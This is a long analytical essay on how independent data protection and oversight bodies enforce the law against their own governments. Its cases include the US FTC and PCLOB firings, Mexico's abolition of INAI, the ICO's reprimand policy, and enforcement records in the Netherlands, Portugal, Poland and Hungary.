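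Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and leaves the matter to Congress and the President. Congress had protected the heads of commissions like the FTC from at-will removal since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. She agreed that accountability matters, but said that other values, such as impartiality and continuity, matter too. Even under the old rule, a President could choose the FTC's chair, influence its budget and remove a negligent commissioner, and the agency's priorities had changed from one administration to the next.

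Sotomayor also pointed out that other safeguards depend on removal protection. Capping the number of commissioners from one party achieves little if the President can fire everyone from the other party. The President could then use commissions to punish his enemies and do favours for his allies. But she conceded that neither side knew for certain whether the new arrangement would bring the benefits the majority expected.

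European and American judges hardly disagree about how the threat of dismissal works. In 1935 the Supreme Court thought it "quite evident" that an official who serves at another's pleasure will not stay independent of that person. Chief Justice Roberts later wrote that officers are truly subordinate only if the President can remove them at will. The American majority regards the resulting obedience as the purpose of at-will removal, while the European judges regard it as a defect. Both groups presumed this effect without measuring it.

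### An exception for the central bank

The majority was careful not to extend its ruling to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It said the bank might belong to a "distinct historical tradition" going back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not fully control.

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about the President's attempt to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook for cause. The vote was five to four, according to Ballotpedia. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. But the opinion also discussed why a central bank needs independence. Sotomayor quotes its statement that even the "suspicion" of political manipulation of monetary policy could cause calamities.

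This is close to the European judges' demand that data protection authorities stay above suspicion of partiality. Sotomayor asked why the concern should apply only to money. The majority's answer relies on history, so a technology regulator could need independence just as much in practice and still not qualify, because the early republic had no institution like it.

### Technology enforcement at the FTC before and after

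A footnote in the majority opinion lists several large judgments the FTC has obtained, including $425 million against the credit bureau Equifax in 2019 and $2.5 billion against Amazon on 25 September 2025. The Amazon judgment came six months after the firings, so a commission without Democrats could still win a large sum from a technology company.

However, the agency filed the Amazon lawsuit in 2023, under the previous administration. The result is evidence that the agency did not drop an inherited case, but it is little guide to which new cases the remaining commissioners will open. The Equifax judgment came during Trump's first term, when commissioners still had removal protection, and it concerned a different kind of violation. Comparing the two sums would therefore not reveal an effect of the firings.

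Judgment totals cannot show whether the firings weakened technology enforcement. A sound comparison would follow investigations that began before and after March 2025, including those the agency dropped without announcing it. It would also have to separate companies with ties to the administration from their competitors, and account for the change in priorities that a new president brings even when commissioners' jobs are secure.

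### The surveillance board loses its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) bears more directly on enforcement against the state, because it checks whether the US executive's counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. It can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot fine an intelligence agency.

On 21 January 2025 the White House told the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign within two days or lose their posts. It then dismissed the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and the members Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, noted that the White House had given no grounds and that only one part-time member, the Republican Beth Williams, remained. The Record reported that the board needs at least three members to start an inquiry or complete a policy recommendation.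 The dismissals therefore left it unable to open a new inquiry, whatever its remaining member wanted.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* traces the lawsuit that Felten and LeBlanc brought. The board's statute did not expressly limit the President's power to dismiss members. In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton found that Congress had implied such a limit by making the board independent, and he ordered the government to reinstate both men. An appeals court suspended the order on 1 July, reasoning that the statute would have to limit dismissal clearly, and later paused the appeal until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*.

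In April 2026, when Section 702 was about to lapse, the board's staff published a report on it. The law lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the report largely praised the programme's value, and civil liberties groups questioned its findings. The findings may be correct, but the executive had removed three of the four people who could have challenged them internally, so readers have little way of knowing whether a full board would have agreed.

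### Where the two rules meet

These American disputes matter to European companies because EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. Transfers are easiest if the European Commission has found that a country protects data adequately. IAPP's *What Slaughter and a World Cup penalty have in common* explains that one criterion is whether the country has effective, independent supervisory authorities. The Commission's finding for the United States, the 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework, covers companies that promise to follow certain privacy rules, and the FTC enforces those promises. The framework relies on other bodies, including the PCLOB and a Data Protection Review Court that hears complaints from Europeans, to limit government surveillance.

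The CJEU annulled two earlier frameworks, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts that both cases arose from complaints by the Austrian activist Max Schrems and concerned US surveillance. In 2020, the judges objected that the ombudsperson who handled complaints under Privacy Shield reported to the Secretary of State and had no special guarantee against dismissal.

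The French MP Philippe Latombe made a similar objection to the new review court, and argued that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the CJEU, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It rejected his arguments on their merits without deciding whether he had the right to sue, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. On independence, the General Court noted that only the Attorney General could dismiss the review court's judges, and only for cause.

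The General Court assessed the framework as it stood when the Commission adopted it in 2023, so the judgment does not cover the later firings at the PCLOB and the FTC. The Commission has to monitor such changes and can suspend or repeal its decision. A President can dismiss an official in a day, while a European court may spend years reviewing the rules that were in force before the dismissal.

Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on 19 November that he was still waiting for a judgment. Schrems had begun drafting a separate challenge based on *Slaughter* but had not filed it.

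Since *Slaughter*, the debate has centred on the FTC. Schrems's organisation noyb counted 259 references to the agency in the Commission's decision, and its *US Supreme Court just blew EU-US data transfers* calls on the Commission to withdraw the decision. In July, the European Data Protection Board asked for a review. Its chair, Anu Talus, pointed out that the decision expressly cites the rule the Supreme Court struck down, under which a President could remove a commissioner only for one of the three grounds.

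Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that the ruling had no practical impact. According to Duball, he reasoned that the FTC keeps its legal authority over companies' promises and that most complaints end with the company, an independent complaints body or arbitration before they reach the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data.

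Greenstein's first reason doesn't answer the objection, which is about the FTC's independence rather than its powers. An agency with full authority to sue a company can still hesitate if the company's owner is close to the President. His second reason is better because it limits how much depends on the FTC. But the FTC is the last resort when a company ignores everyone else, and a company that expects it not to act has less reason to cooperate earlier.

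In *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) support Klingvall's distinction and reject the claim that the ruling applies equally to the review court. One difference is that the executive itself promised not to dismiss that court's judges without cause, whereas *Slaughter* concerned a limit that Congress had imposed on the President. But a later administration can withdraw that promise, because it rests on executive order and regulation.

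Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) advises companies to assume at least a reasonable possibility that the CJEU will annul the framework when asked. That seems a fair estimate. The FTC would fail the "mere risk" test from the German case if the Court applied it. But an outside country only has to offer protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, not identical institutions, and the Court's earlier rulings on transfers did not treat the FTC's independence as a major issue. The Court could therefore uphold the framework without approving of the American rule.

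### Mexico abolishes its institute

Neither the European nor the American ruling fully deals with a government that abolishes the regulator itself. In the EU, the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights require an independent data protection authority, so a member state can replace its authority but must always have one. Mexico had put its National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI) in its constitution, but a constitution protects an institution only until a large enough majority amends it.

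INAI supervised the use of personal data by companies and public bodies. It also decided appeals from people to whom a public body had refused information, and could order the body to release it. The Senate chose its seven commissioners. Vacancies had already kept the commissioners from meeting for several months in 2023, after the President vetoed two of the Senate's choices. Vacancies also stopped the work of the American surveillance board.

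A constitutional amendment of December 2024 abolished the institute, and the laws that carried it out took effect on 21 March 2025. The government argued that the institute was expensive and duplicated work that ministries could do. Its data protection tasks went to the Secretariat of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance, a ministry whose head the President appoints and can dismiss. Appeals against the federal executive's refusals to release information went to Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), a body inside the same ministry. The executive therefore decides appeals against its own refusals, and it gained this power without having to dismiss any commissioner for misconduct.

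The reform changed who makes the rulings, but this does not prove that the rulings changed. The most useful figure would be the share of appeals that citizens win before and after March 2025, for the same ministries and kinds of request. The number of orders against the government would be a poor substitute, because people who distrust the new body may stop appealing to it. Orders would then become rarer even if its officials judged every case as the institute had.

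## Control by budget, staffing and legal exemption

A government can prevent a regulator from acting against the state without abolishing it, instructing it or dismissing its head early. It can give the regulator too little money or too few specialists. It can also exempt public bodies from fines, or from the law itself. The enforcement record of a regulator that chooses to treat public bodies gently looks much like that of one that cannot act.

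### Who sets the budget

The most detailed evidence on funding comes from interviews FRA published in 2024. At most authorities, its interviewers spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for cooperation with other bodies, and an official who handled complaints, investigations or sanctions. The questions covered nine topics, including resources, independence and sanctions. FRA promised interviewees confidentiality and did not verify their answers.

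Officials speak more freely about a ministry when it cannot identify them. But FRA does not name the countries it criticises, so readers cannot check a complaint about money against the budget in question. Regulators, like most public bodies, also have a reason to call themselves underfunded. At two authorities, legal officers said they lacked the resources to open certain investigations, while their managers thought the resources were sufficient.

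In most EU countries the authority sends its budget request to a ministry, often the justice ministry. The ministry may not control how the authority divides its money, but it may be able to cut the total. In one country this ministry also ran large national databases of sensitive data, so the authority had to supervise the body that approved its budget. A few interviewees said that if an authority does not investigate such a ministry, people may suspect a conflict of interest even where there is none.

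Ministries can also hinder authorities by delaying their budgets. Two authorities waited about two years for an annual budget. At another, the director needed the justice ministry's approval for leave and business trips. An interviewee imagined the ministry refusing a trip to a European meeting because the director had ruled against the ministry, but did not claim that this had happened.

Interviewees mostly gave mundane reasons for low budgets. Some finance ministries thought data protection hindered innovation and earned the state nothing. In four countries, officials refused an increase because they believed the authority's tasks had not changed. Most interviewees said their authority worked independently of the government. Low budgets are therefore weak evidence that governments want to punish their regulators, but they can limit how many investigators an authority has, whatever the ministry's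 motive.

In its first review of the GDPR, in 2020, the European Commission reported that data protection authorities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway had together increased their staff by 42 percent and their budgets by 49 percent. But their workload also grew. In 2023, 20 authorities told the European Data Protection Board that their funding was insufficient, and 23 said they had too few staff, compared with 24 the year before.

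These figures are the authorities' own assessments. Evidence from the ministries that fund them is more convincing, since a ministry has little reason to exaggerate what its regulator needs. Three studies commissioned by the Dutch justice ministry confirmed that the Dutch authority had financial problems. A 2021 audit by the Lithuanian justice ministry found that Lithuania's authority needed twice as many staff.

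### Too few specialists

Even an authority with enough posts may be unable to fill them with qualified people. Interviewees in at least eight countries told FRA that they struggled to do so, particularly where they had to recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. At least eight authorities trained computer specialists who then left for better pay in the private sector. One authority had only two IT experts.

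A lack of technical expertise affects cases against the state because government systems are large and complex. One interviewee described having to assess a plan to move public administration data into the cloud. An authority that cannot examine such a system itself has to rely on what the ministry tells it. Another interviewee said that the police knew how to retrieve data from a server and the authority did not. If that authority investigates the police, they will understand the evidence better than its own staff.

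### How complaints displace investigations

The GDPR requires an authority to handle every complaint, although the authority only has to investigate each one "to the extent appropriate". When the authority starts an investigation itself, no complainant is waiting for the result, so staff tend to do this work in whatever time is left after handling complaints.

Suppose an authority has 40 caseworkers, each of whom can close 250 complaints a year. If 9,000 complaints arrive, 36 caseworkers handle them and four are free for investigations the authority starts itself. If complaints rise by 10 percent, to 9,900, they take up the time of 39.6 caseworkers, and the authority loses 90 percent of its capacity for its own investigations without any cut in its budget.

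Actual increases have been much larger. An interviewee at one EU authority reported 80 percent more complaints over two years. The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), received over 40,000 complaints in 2024/25 and 66,000 in 2025/26 before the year had ended, its head reported in *John Edwards speaks at IAPP UK Intensive 2026* (Edwards, 2026). He argued that a regulator that tried to answer every demand would be "reacting to noise".

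The shift towards complaints favours the state wherever people cannot see what it does with their data. A patient notices when a hospital refuses to hand over a medical file, but few people know which databases the police have linked. One of FRA's interviewees said of the present system, "We are dealing with trees, instead of the forest." Most of them wanted to do more investigations of their own, partly to find violations that nobody could complain about.

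Besides getting more money, an authority can free up staff time by reorganising its work. Denmark's authority changed how it handled complaints and cut the time for a case from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. FRA reports that the authority used the time it saved for preventive work such as advice and public information, so faster complaint handling does not necessarily lead to more investigation of ministries.

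### Public bodies that an authority cannot fine

Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each country decide whether, and to what extent, its authority may fine public bodies. The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) compared the rules in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway:

| Treatment of public bodies | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| No fines | 37 percent |
| Reduced fines | 33 percent |
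| Same rules as for companies | 27 percent |

Italy, the Netherlands and Portugal are among the countries that apply the same penalty rules to public bodies as to companies, while Germany, France, Sweden and Belgium are among those that do not. The review found no clear pattern behind these choices, which seem to reflect each country's legal system and regulatory history. Formal independence does not explain them either. Germany has special penalty rules for public bodies even though its federal commissioner has strong protection from the executive.

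An authority that cannot fine a ministry keeps its other powers but loses one way to get the ministry's attention. One of FRA's interviewees said that the authority usually dealt with junior IT staff at companies before the GDPR, but met directors and lawyers after sanctions increased.

Belgium's exemption led to a long dispute about which organisations count as public. *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view* (Rijo, 2026) traces the case, C-458/25. A private non-profit association runs schools with public subsidies. One of its schools sent pupils an online survey about their well-being without first telling their parents, and a father complained in July 2019. In June 2020 the Belgian authority found four violations, including collecting more data than necessary. It ordered the association to comply with the law and fined it €2,000.

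The association argued that the subsidies made it a public body, which Belgian law protects from GDPR fines. The case then went back and forth:

1. In November 2020 the Market Court, which hears appeals against the authority, found that the authority had not given sufficient reasons on the exemption.
2. In March 2021 the authority imposed a new fine of €1,000. It reasoned that a subsidised school was a public authority under Belgian law but not under Article 83(7).
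3. The Market Court annulled this fine in October 2021. The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court, set that judgment aside in January 2023.
4. The Market Court annulled the fine again in February 2024. The authority appealed once more, and the Court of Cassation referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

On 10 September 2026 Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona advised that Belgian law cannot prevent the authority from fining a private association of this kind. The Court had not ruled by early December.

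The authority pursued such a small fine because the case will determine whom it can fine. If every country could define "public body" as broadly as it liked, a government could extend its own immunity to private contractors, including its political allies. The Advocate General's view would limit that, but it would not help the authority fine a ministry, which Belgium is free to exempt. Even if the authority wins, it will have spent more than six years defending a fine too small to cover many hours of a lawyer's time.

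### Exemption from the law itself

An exemption from data protection law can remove an authority's power to issue orders and bans, as well as its power to fine. The extent of the loss depends on the kind of state activity involved.

Police use of data is still partly subject to independent oversight. When police use data to prevent or investigate crime, a 2016 EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. The directive requires an independent authority with access to the data and the power to correct violations, but it leaves more of the details to national law than the GDPR does. The same authority may therefore have weaker powers over a police database than over a hospital's.

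National security is outside EU data protection law because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. Each country decides whether its data protection authority, a special commission or a parliamentary committee oversees the intelligence services. The GDPR's guarantees of independence do not apply to that choice.

Countries can also restrict some of the GDPR's rights and duties for purposes such as defence and public security, if this is necessary and proportionate. Several interviewees told FRA that such broad exemptions made it difficult to investigate public bodies. One criticised a large reduction in the authority's powers over bodies that deal with security or human rights. Some Asian laws go further and let governments exempt their own agencies from most of the rules.

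Some secrecy is justified, because surveillance of a suspected spy would fail if the suspect could ask to see the file. But an inspector with a security clearance could examine the file without telling the suspect, so the need for secrecy does not justify having no independent inspection.

The scope of the exemption therefore depends largely on who decides what counts as national security. The EU Court of Justice has held that a parliamentary inquiry into the executive must follow the GDPR unless the inquiry itself serves to safeguard national security. FRA concludes that a public body is not exempt just because it works on national security, and that each use of data needs its own assessment. For example, an interior ministry's security work would not exempt it from the rules when it handles job applications from office staff.

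In the UK, a minister can sign a certificate stating that national security requires an exemption for certain data. The certificate is conclusive evidence of that, although anyone it directly affects can appeal to a tribunal. A member of the executive therefore makes the first decision about which government files are beyond the regulator's powers.

### The UK's choice to reprimand

An authority that can fine a ministry may decide not to. Under EU law, an authority that finds a violation may take the circumstances into account and impose no sanction, as Wery (2024) explains in *L’autorité de contrôle est-elle obligée de sanctionner une violation du RGPD ?*. The best-documented policy of this kind is in the UK, where Parliament allowed the ICO to fine public bodies and the Commissioner then chose to do so rarely.

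The policy began when staff recommended a fine for an NHS trust, which runs public health services. According to the ICO (2022), the Commissioner asked how the trust was funded and then reviewed the approach to all public authorities. In an open letter that June, the Commissioner announced a two-year trial in which the ICO would publicise cases along with the fine it would otherwise have imposed (Edwards, 2022). In return, he expected senior officials to invest time and money in data protection, and he promised to "look again" if he did not see improvements.

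His main reason was that a fine on a public body reduces the budget for public services. If a hospital leaks its patients' data, a fine could punish those patients a second time, as the ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024) argues. Another reason is that public bodies do not seek profit. The ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) argues that approaching senior officials or a parliamentary committee often achieves more than a fine.

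When a regulator fines a public hospital, the money goes to the Treasury, which can return it so that patients lose nothing. If the Treasury keeps it, the hospital has less to spend, but managers who fear that loss may protect data better. The budget argument against fines therefore holds only if they harm services more than they improve managers' conduct, which is more plausible for a small clinic than for a large ministry.

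During the trial, the ICO imposed four fines on public bodies, totalling £1.2 million. In its review, the ICO estimates that the total could have reached £23.2 million without the policy. It issued about 77 reprimands, 54 percent more than in the previous two years, and four fifths of them went to the public sector. It made limited use of enforcement notices, which can compel an organisation to change.

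The largest known beneficiary was the Department for Education, which avoided a fine after gambling companies used pupils' records to check customers' ages. ITPro's *ICO* reports that Edwards put the usual fine at £10 million, and that the department's later corrections counted in its favour. In 2023 the ICO fined TikTok more than £12 million for misusing children's data, according to IAPP's *ICO's Edwards reflects on tenure as commissioner amid rapid change*. The violations differed, but a company could not have expected the ICO to waive a £10 million fine on the grounds that the money would come out of the company's budget.

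### What the trial achieved

The ICO's own economists reviewed the trial, though they had not designed or run it. They consulted more than 150 people outside the office, mainly chief operating officers and data protection officers, the employees who monitor an organisation's compliance. Their support for the policy is not surprising, because most worked for the kind of organisation it spared from fines.

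About a third of respondents thought the ICO's closer engagement had improved compliance, and the same share saw no improvement. The results were best in central government, where the ICO had concentrated its efforts. Nearly half of the data protection officers there reported new or better procedures, and several departments said published reprimands had helped get senior managers' attention. But the review found little clear evidence of the extra money Edwards had asked for in return.

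Elsewhere, including in local councils, several data protection officers said that the weaker threat of fines made it harder to get resources. Some public bodies believed that the ICO had stopped regulating them. These answers deserve some weight because the respondents' employers benefited from the leniency, although the officers also have an interest in larger budgets for their own work.

Reports of data breaches in the wider public sector rose by 5 percent in the first year of the trial and by a further 19 percent in the second. Central government was the only part where reports did not rise in both years. The review did not attribute the trend to the policy. The ICO's engagement with central government might have worked, but an organisation that takes data protection more seriously may also report more of its breaches.

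Critics quoted in the review objected that light-touch regulation had a poor record of preventing harm. Others wanted the ICO to be equally lenient with companies. Their disagreement is partly about fairness. Companies can ask why they are still fined if reprimands work as well as the ICO believes, but citizens need better protection from public bodies if reprimands are less effective than that.

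Edwards kept the policy. Since November 2025 the ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025) has reserved fines for the "most egregious cases", based on the harm to people, the degree of intent or negligence, and any previous violations. The highest fine under the policy is still the £750,000 that the Police Service of Northern Ireland received for exposing its entire workforce's data, according to DAC Beachcroft's *PR and penalties*. Edwards defended his approach by noting that almost half of Scottish local authorities now achieve at least 90 percent compliance on people's requests for their own data, but he did not give the earlier figure for comparison.

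The policy's effect resembles prior compliance, because the regulator treats ministries more leniently than companies. But unlike an official who quietly avoids annoying a minister, Edwards announced the policy, gave his reasons and published an estimate of the fines he had not imposed. The public can dispute the policy, and a later commissioner can reverse it.

### Where formal independence helps

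Formal independence helps most with the everyday management of money and staff. The GDPR gives an authority a separate budget and its own employees, so a ministry cannot move its investigators to other work or decide which cases they spend their time on. But a ministry can still keep the total budget small, because the GDPR requires sufficient resources without saying how much is sufficient. Among other remedies, FRA recommends independent reviews of authorities' workloads, which would at least let someone other than the ministry judge how much money is enough.

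Independence does not remove legal exemptions. Even a commissioner whom nobody can dismiss cannot fine a ministry that parliament has exempted, or inspect an intelligence service outside the authority's jurisdiction. Independence also protects a commissioner's choice to be lenient, since a government that wanted heavier fines on its own departments could not order them.

These barriers also make enforcement records hard to compare. A Belgian authority that never fines a ministry does so because the law forbids such fines, while a Dutch one with the same record may be timid, short of staff or supervising unusually careful ministries. A fair comparison has to account for each authority's legal powers and staffing.

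## European authorities' record against their own governments

Data protection authorities across the EU have nearly the same legal protection under Article 52 of the GDPR and the articles around it, but that protection does not determine how they treat their own governments. Since 2020, the Dutch authority has fined its finance minister twice, while the Hungarian authority has found nothing wrong with its government's use of spyware. The Polish authority rejected complaints about the misuse of voter data under one of its presidents and imposed fines over the same misuse under the next.

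Some of these differences are legal, since countries may exempt public bodies from fines and EU data protection law does not cover intelligence services.

### Dutch fines on the tax administration

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), said the country's tax administration had acted unlawfully and discriminated by using nationality, among other things, to decide which childcare benefit recipients to check. The administration, which pays out these benefits, had over many years wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay large sums, often because of small errors on a form. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the administration should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018.

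On 25 November 2021 the AP fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax administration, a total of €2.75 million. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) bases the fine on the rule that a public body may use personal data only if its public task makes this necessary. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported that the AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, conceded that the fine could not undo the harm but called it a step in a wider recovery.

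In April 2022 the AP imposed a further €3.7 million over a blacklist, the "fraud identification facility" (FSV), on which the administration recorded people it suspected of fraud. The list wrongly labelled some people as fraudsters. An internal investigation also found that staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The fine had six parts, which EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* itemises:

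| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis for the list | €1,000,000 |
| No specific purpose described in advance | €750,000 |
| Incorrect and obsolete information | €750,000 |
| Inadequate security | €500,000 |
| Waiting over a year to consult the internal privacy supervisor about the risks | €450,000 |
| Keeping data far too long | €250,000 |

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted in its decision that the minister did not dispute the facts and admitted the violations. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government called the verdict hard and unmistakable and accepted that the tax administration needed fundamental improvements.

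The second fine came too late to stop the blacklist, which the administration had switched off in February 2020 after press reports. The fines were also small for a government. Together they came to €6.45 million, enough to pay 215 parents the €30,000 that the government had promised each affected parent. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Inge van Dijk* (2022), a member of parliament asked whether the finance ministry would pay the second fine out of its own budget.

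Supervision by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has lasted longer. Its *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a letter to the junior finance minister, reassesses how the tax administration organises its privacy work, as part of the AP's intensified supervision. Repeated checks like this probably put more pressure on a ministry than a single fine paid with public money.

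The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had been reporting on the affair since 2018, and the government had resigned over it in January 2021, so by the time of the first fine the AP did not have to expose the affair or fight the minister over it. But the people responsible were still in power. The finance minister stayed on as a caretaker until January 2022, when the same four parties formed a new government under the same prime minister, Mark Rutte.

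Wolfsen was also a few months from the end of his first six-year term when the AP imposed the blacklist fine. The government could have refused him a second term, but it reappointed him. The hope of reappointment therefore does not always stop a regulator from fining a minister, at least one who has already admitted fault.

### A Portuguese order during the census

Portugal's authority, the CNPD, intervened while the violation was still going on. The National Institute of Statistics (INE) collected 2021 census responses online and hired the US company Cloudflare to help run the website. The contract allowed transfers of census data to the United States, less than a year after the CJEU annulled Privacy Shield. After several complaints and a quick investigation, the CNPD gave INE 12 hours to stop sending data to the US or any other country without adequate protection, according to the EDPB's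 *Census 2021* (2021). The CNPD issued the order on 27 April 2021, about a week after the online census opened, and INE stopped using Cloudflare.

On 2 November 2022 Portugal's data protection authority (CNPD) fined the National Institute of Statistics (INE) €4.3 million for several violations in its handling of sensitive data (DLA Piper, *Portuguese Data Protection Authority fines the National Institute of Statistics €4.3 million*, 2022). For example, the census asked about health and religion without making it clear enough that people could decline to answer.

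The Portugal News (2022) reported that the authority found five offences, with separate fines totalling €6.5 million. The authority combined them into one lower fine, taking into account that INE had no previous violations. It also criticised INE for relying on the regulator to step in instead of making sure itself that the census was lawful.

The fine was the largest Portugal had issued under the GDPR. Brasseur (2022) noted that the previous record was a €1.25 million fine against the city of Lisbon. The country's two largest GDPR fines at that point were therefore both against public bodies.

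The same government was in office during the census and when the CNPD imposed the fine. But the fine carried little political risk, because it was for a careless contract signed by a statistics office, and nobody accused a minister of using census data against opponents.

### Two Polish presidents and the same voter data

Poland's government wanted to hold the presidential election of 10 May 2020 by post because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The law that would have allowed this was not yet in force, but the government began preparing anyway:

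1. On 16 April the Prime Minister ordered Poczta Polska, the state-owned post office, to prepare the vote.
2. On 20 April Poczta Polska asked the Ministry of Digital Affairs for the data of about 30 million adults from PESEL, the national population register.
3. On 22 April the ministry delivered their names, addresses and identification numbers on a DVD.
4. Between 15 and 22 May, after the plan had collapsed, the data were destroyed.

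Many citizens complained to the Personal Data Protection Office (UODO), but its president at the time, Jan Nowak, considered the complaints unfounded, according to UODO's *Administrative fines for GDPR infringement during correspondence elections in 2020* (2025). The Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, went to court. In September 2020 a Warsaw court found that the Prime Minister's order had no legal basis and grossly violated the law. In February 2021 it also ruled against the ministry's transfer of the data. The Supreme Administrative Court upheld both judgments in 2024.

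Mirosław Wróblewski, who had replaced Nowak that January, then opened proceedings on his own initiative. On 17 March 2025 he fined Poczta Polska PLN 27 million (€6.4 million). He fined the Minister of Digital Affairs, whose ministry had given the post office the data, PLN 100,000 (€24,000), the most the law allows for a public body.

Nowak and Wróblewski led the same authority under the same law and judged the same events, so formal independence cannot explain the difference. The court judgments explain part of it, because the courts had settled that the transfer was unlawful by the time Wróblewski acted, whereas Nowak received the complaints before any ruling. But Nowak could have reconsidered during the almost three years he stayed in office after the Warsaw court had ruled against both the Prime Minister and the ministry.

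Nowak had been a local politician for Law and Justice, which governed Poland in 2020, while Wróblewski had worked for the ombudsman, whose lawsuits exposed the violation. Election by parliament is one of the safeguards on Greenleaf's list, but each time the majority chose a UODO president whose background suited it.

UODO's wider record suggests that the new president mattered. Its fines rose to PLN 64.3 million in 2025, more than 60 times the 2023 total, according to WBJ's *In ‘25 UODO imposed PLN 64.3 mln for GDPR violations* (2026). Even without the fine on Poczta Polska, the 2025 total would have been about 35 times the 2023 total. UODO also imposed large fines on companies such as ING Bank Śląski, which a wish to embarrass the former government would not explain. WBJ instead attributes the increase to regulators' view that organisations had had enough time to adapt to the GDPR.

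However, the new majority elected Wróblewski in January 2024, a month after Law and Justice lost power. His appointment probably explains why UODO began to enforce the law, but the change of government meant that doing so in this case carried little risk for him. The fines punished a decision by the new government's opponents, even though the new government's own minister had to pay them. A fine for something the present government did would be stronger evidence of UODO's independence.

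On 5 March 2026 a Warsaw court annulled the fine on Poczta Polska. According to UODO's *Voivodeship Administrative Court in Warsaw overturns the Personal Data Protection Office’s decision* (2026), the court reasoned that the company could not refuse the Prime Minister's order, which was presumed valid until a court declared it void. The judgment was not final, and UODO could appeal.

If the judgment stands, the only fine for handing over the data of almost 80 percent of the population will be the €24,000 the ministry paid. A government could also protect a state company from the regulator by issuing its wishes as an order. The company would be protected until a court declared the order void, which took four years in this case.

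### Hungary clears its use of Pegasus

In July 2021 an international group of journalists reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE). Clients of the Israeli company NSO Group had apparently chosen the numbers as potential targets for Pegasus, spyware that gives its operator access to almost everything on a phone. The list included the numbers of Hungarian journalists and critics of the government.

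Hungary's authority, the NAIH, opened an inquiry on its own initiative. Its president was Attila Péterfalvi, who had taken over when parliament ended Jóri's term early. In January 2022 he announced that the NAIH had examined about 100 surveillance permits from the justice ministry and found them "legitimate and justified", according to Daily News Hungary's *Spyware scandal*. He confirmed that the secret services had used Pegasus in several of the cases reported in the press, but only for lawful purposes.

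The Hungarian authority NAIH published a report, *Findings of the investigation of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), but its full findings will stay secret until the end of 2050. Prosecutors closed their own investigation in June 2022 because they also considered the surveillance lawful, according to Direkt36's *What happened in Hungary since the Pegasus spyware revelations*. Direkt36, an investigative news site, has a direct interest in the case because two of its journalists were targets.

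The outcome may be due more to Hungarian law than to Péterfalvi. The justice minister authorises surveillance for national security. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found that this system lacked sufficient safeguards. According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *The Hungarian government does everything to cover up the Pegasus affair*, the state ignored the ruling. If a minister can lawfully approve surveillance on broad national security grounds, an inspector who checks whether the permits were lawful will rarely find a violation.

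Zoltán Sas, an opposition politician, chaired the Hungarian parliament's national security committee, where the government held four of the six seats. According to the European Parliament's *Mission report following the mission to Hungary* (2023), he said that the two opposition members had examined complaints for several months and found that the services had followed the law. They then proposed a deeper inquiry in which they could question the agents involved, but the majority voted it down. Sas thought an independent judge should authorise surveillance.

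A 2017 government proposal would have involved the NAIH in authorising surveillance and allowed it to investigate operations while they were under way. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (2024) reported that no legislation had followed. With these powers, the NAIH might have blocked a permit before anyone installed the spyware.

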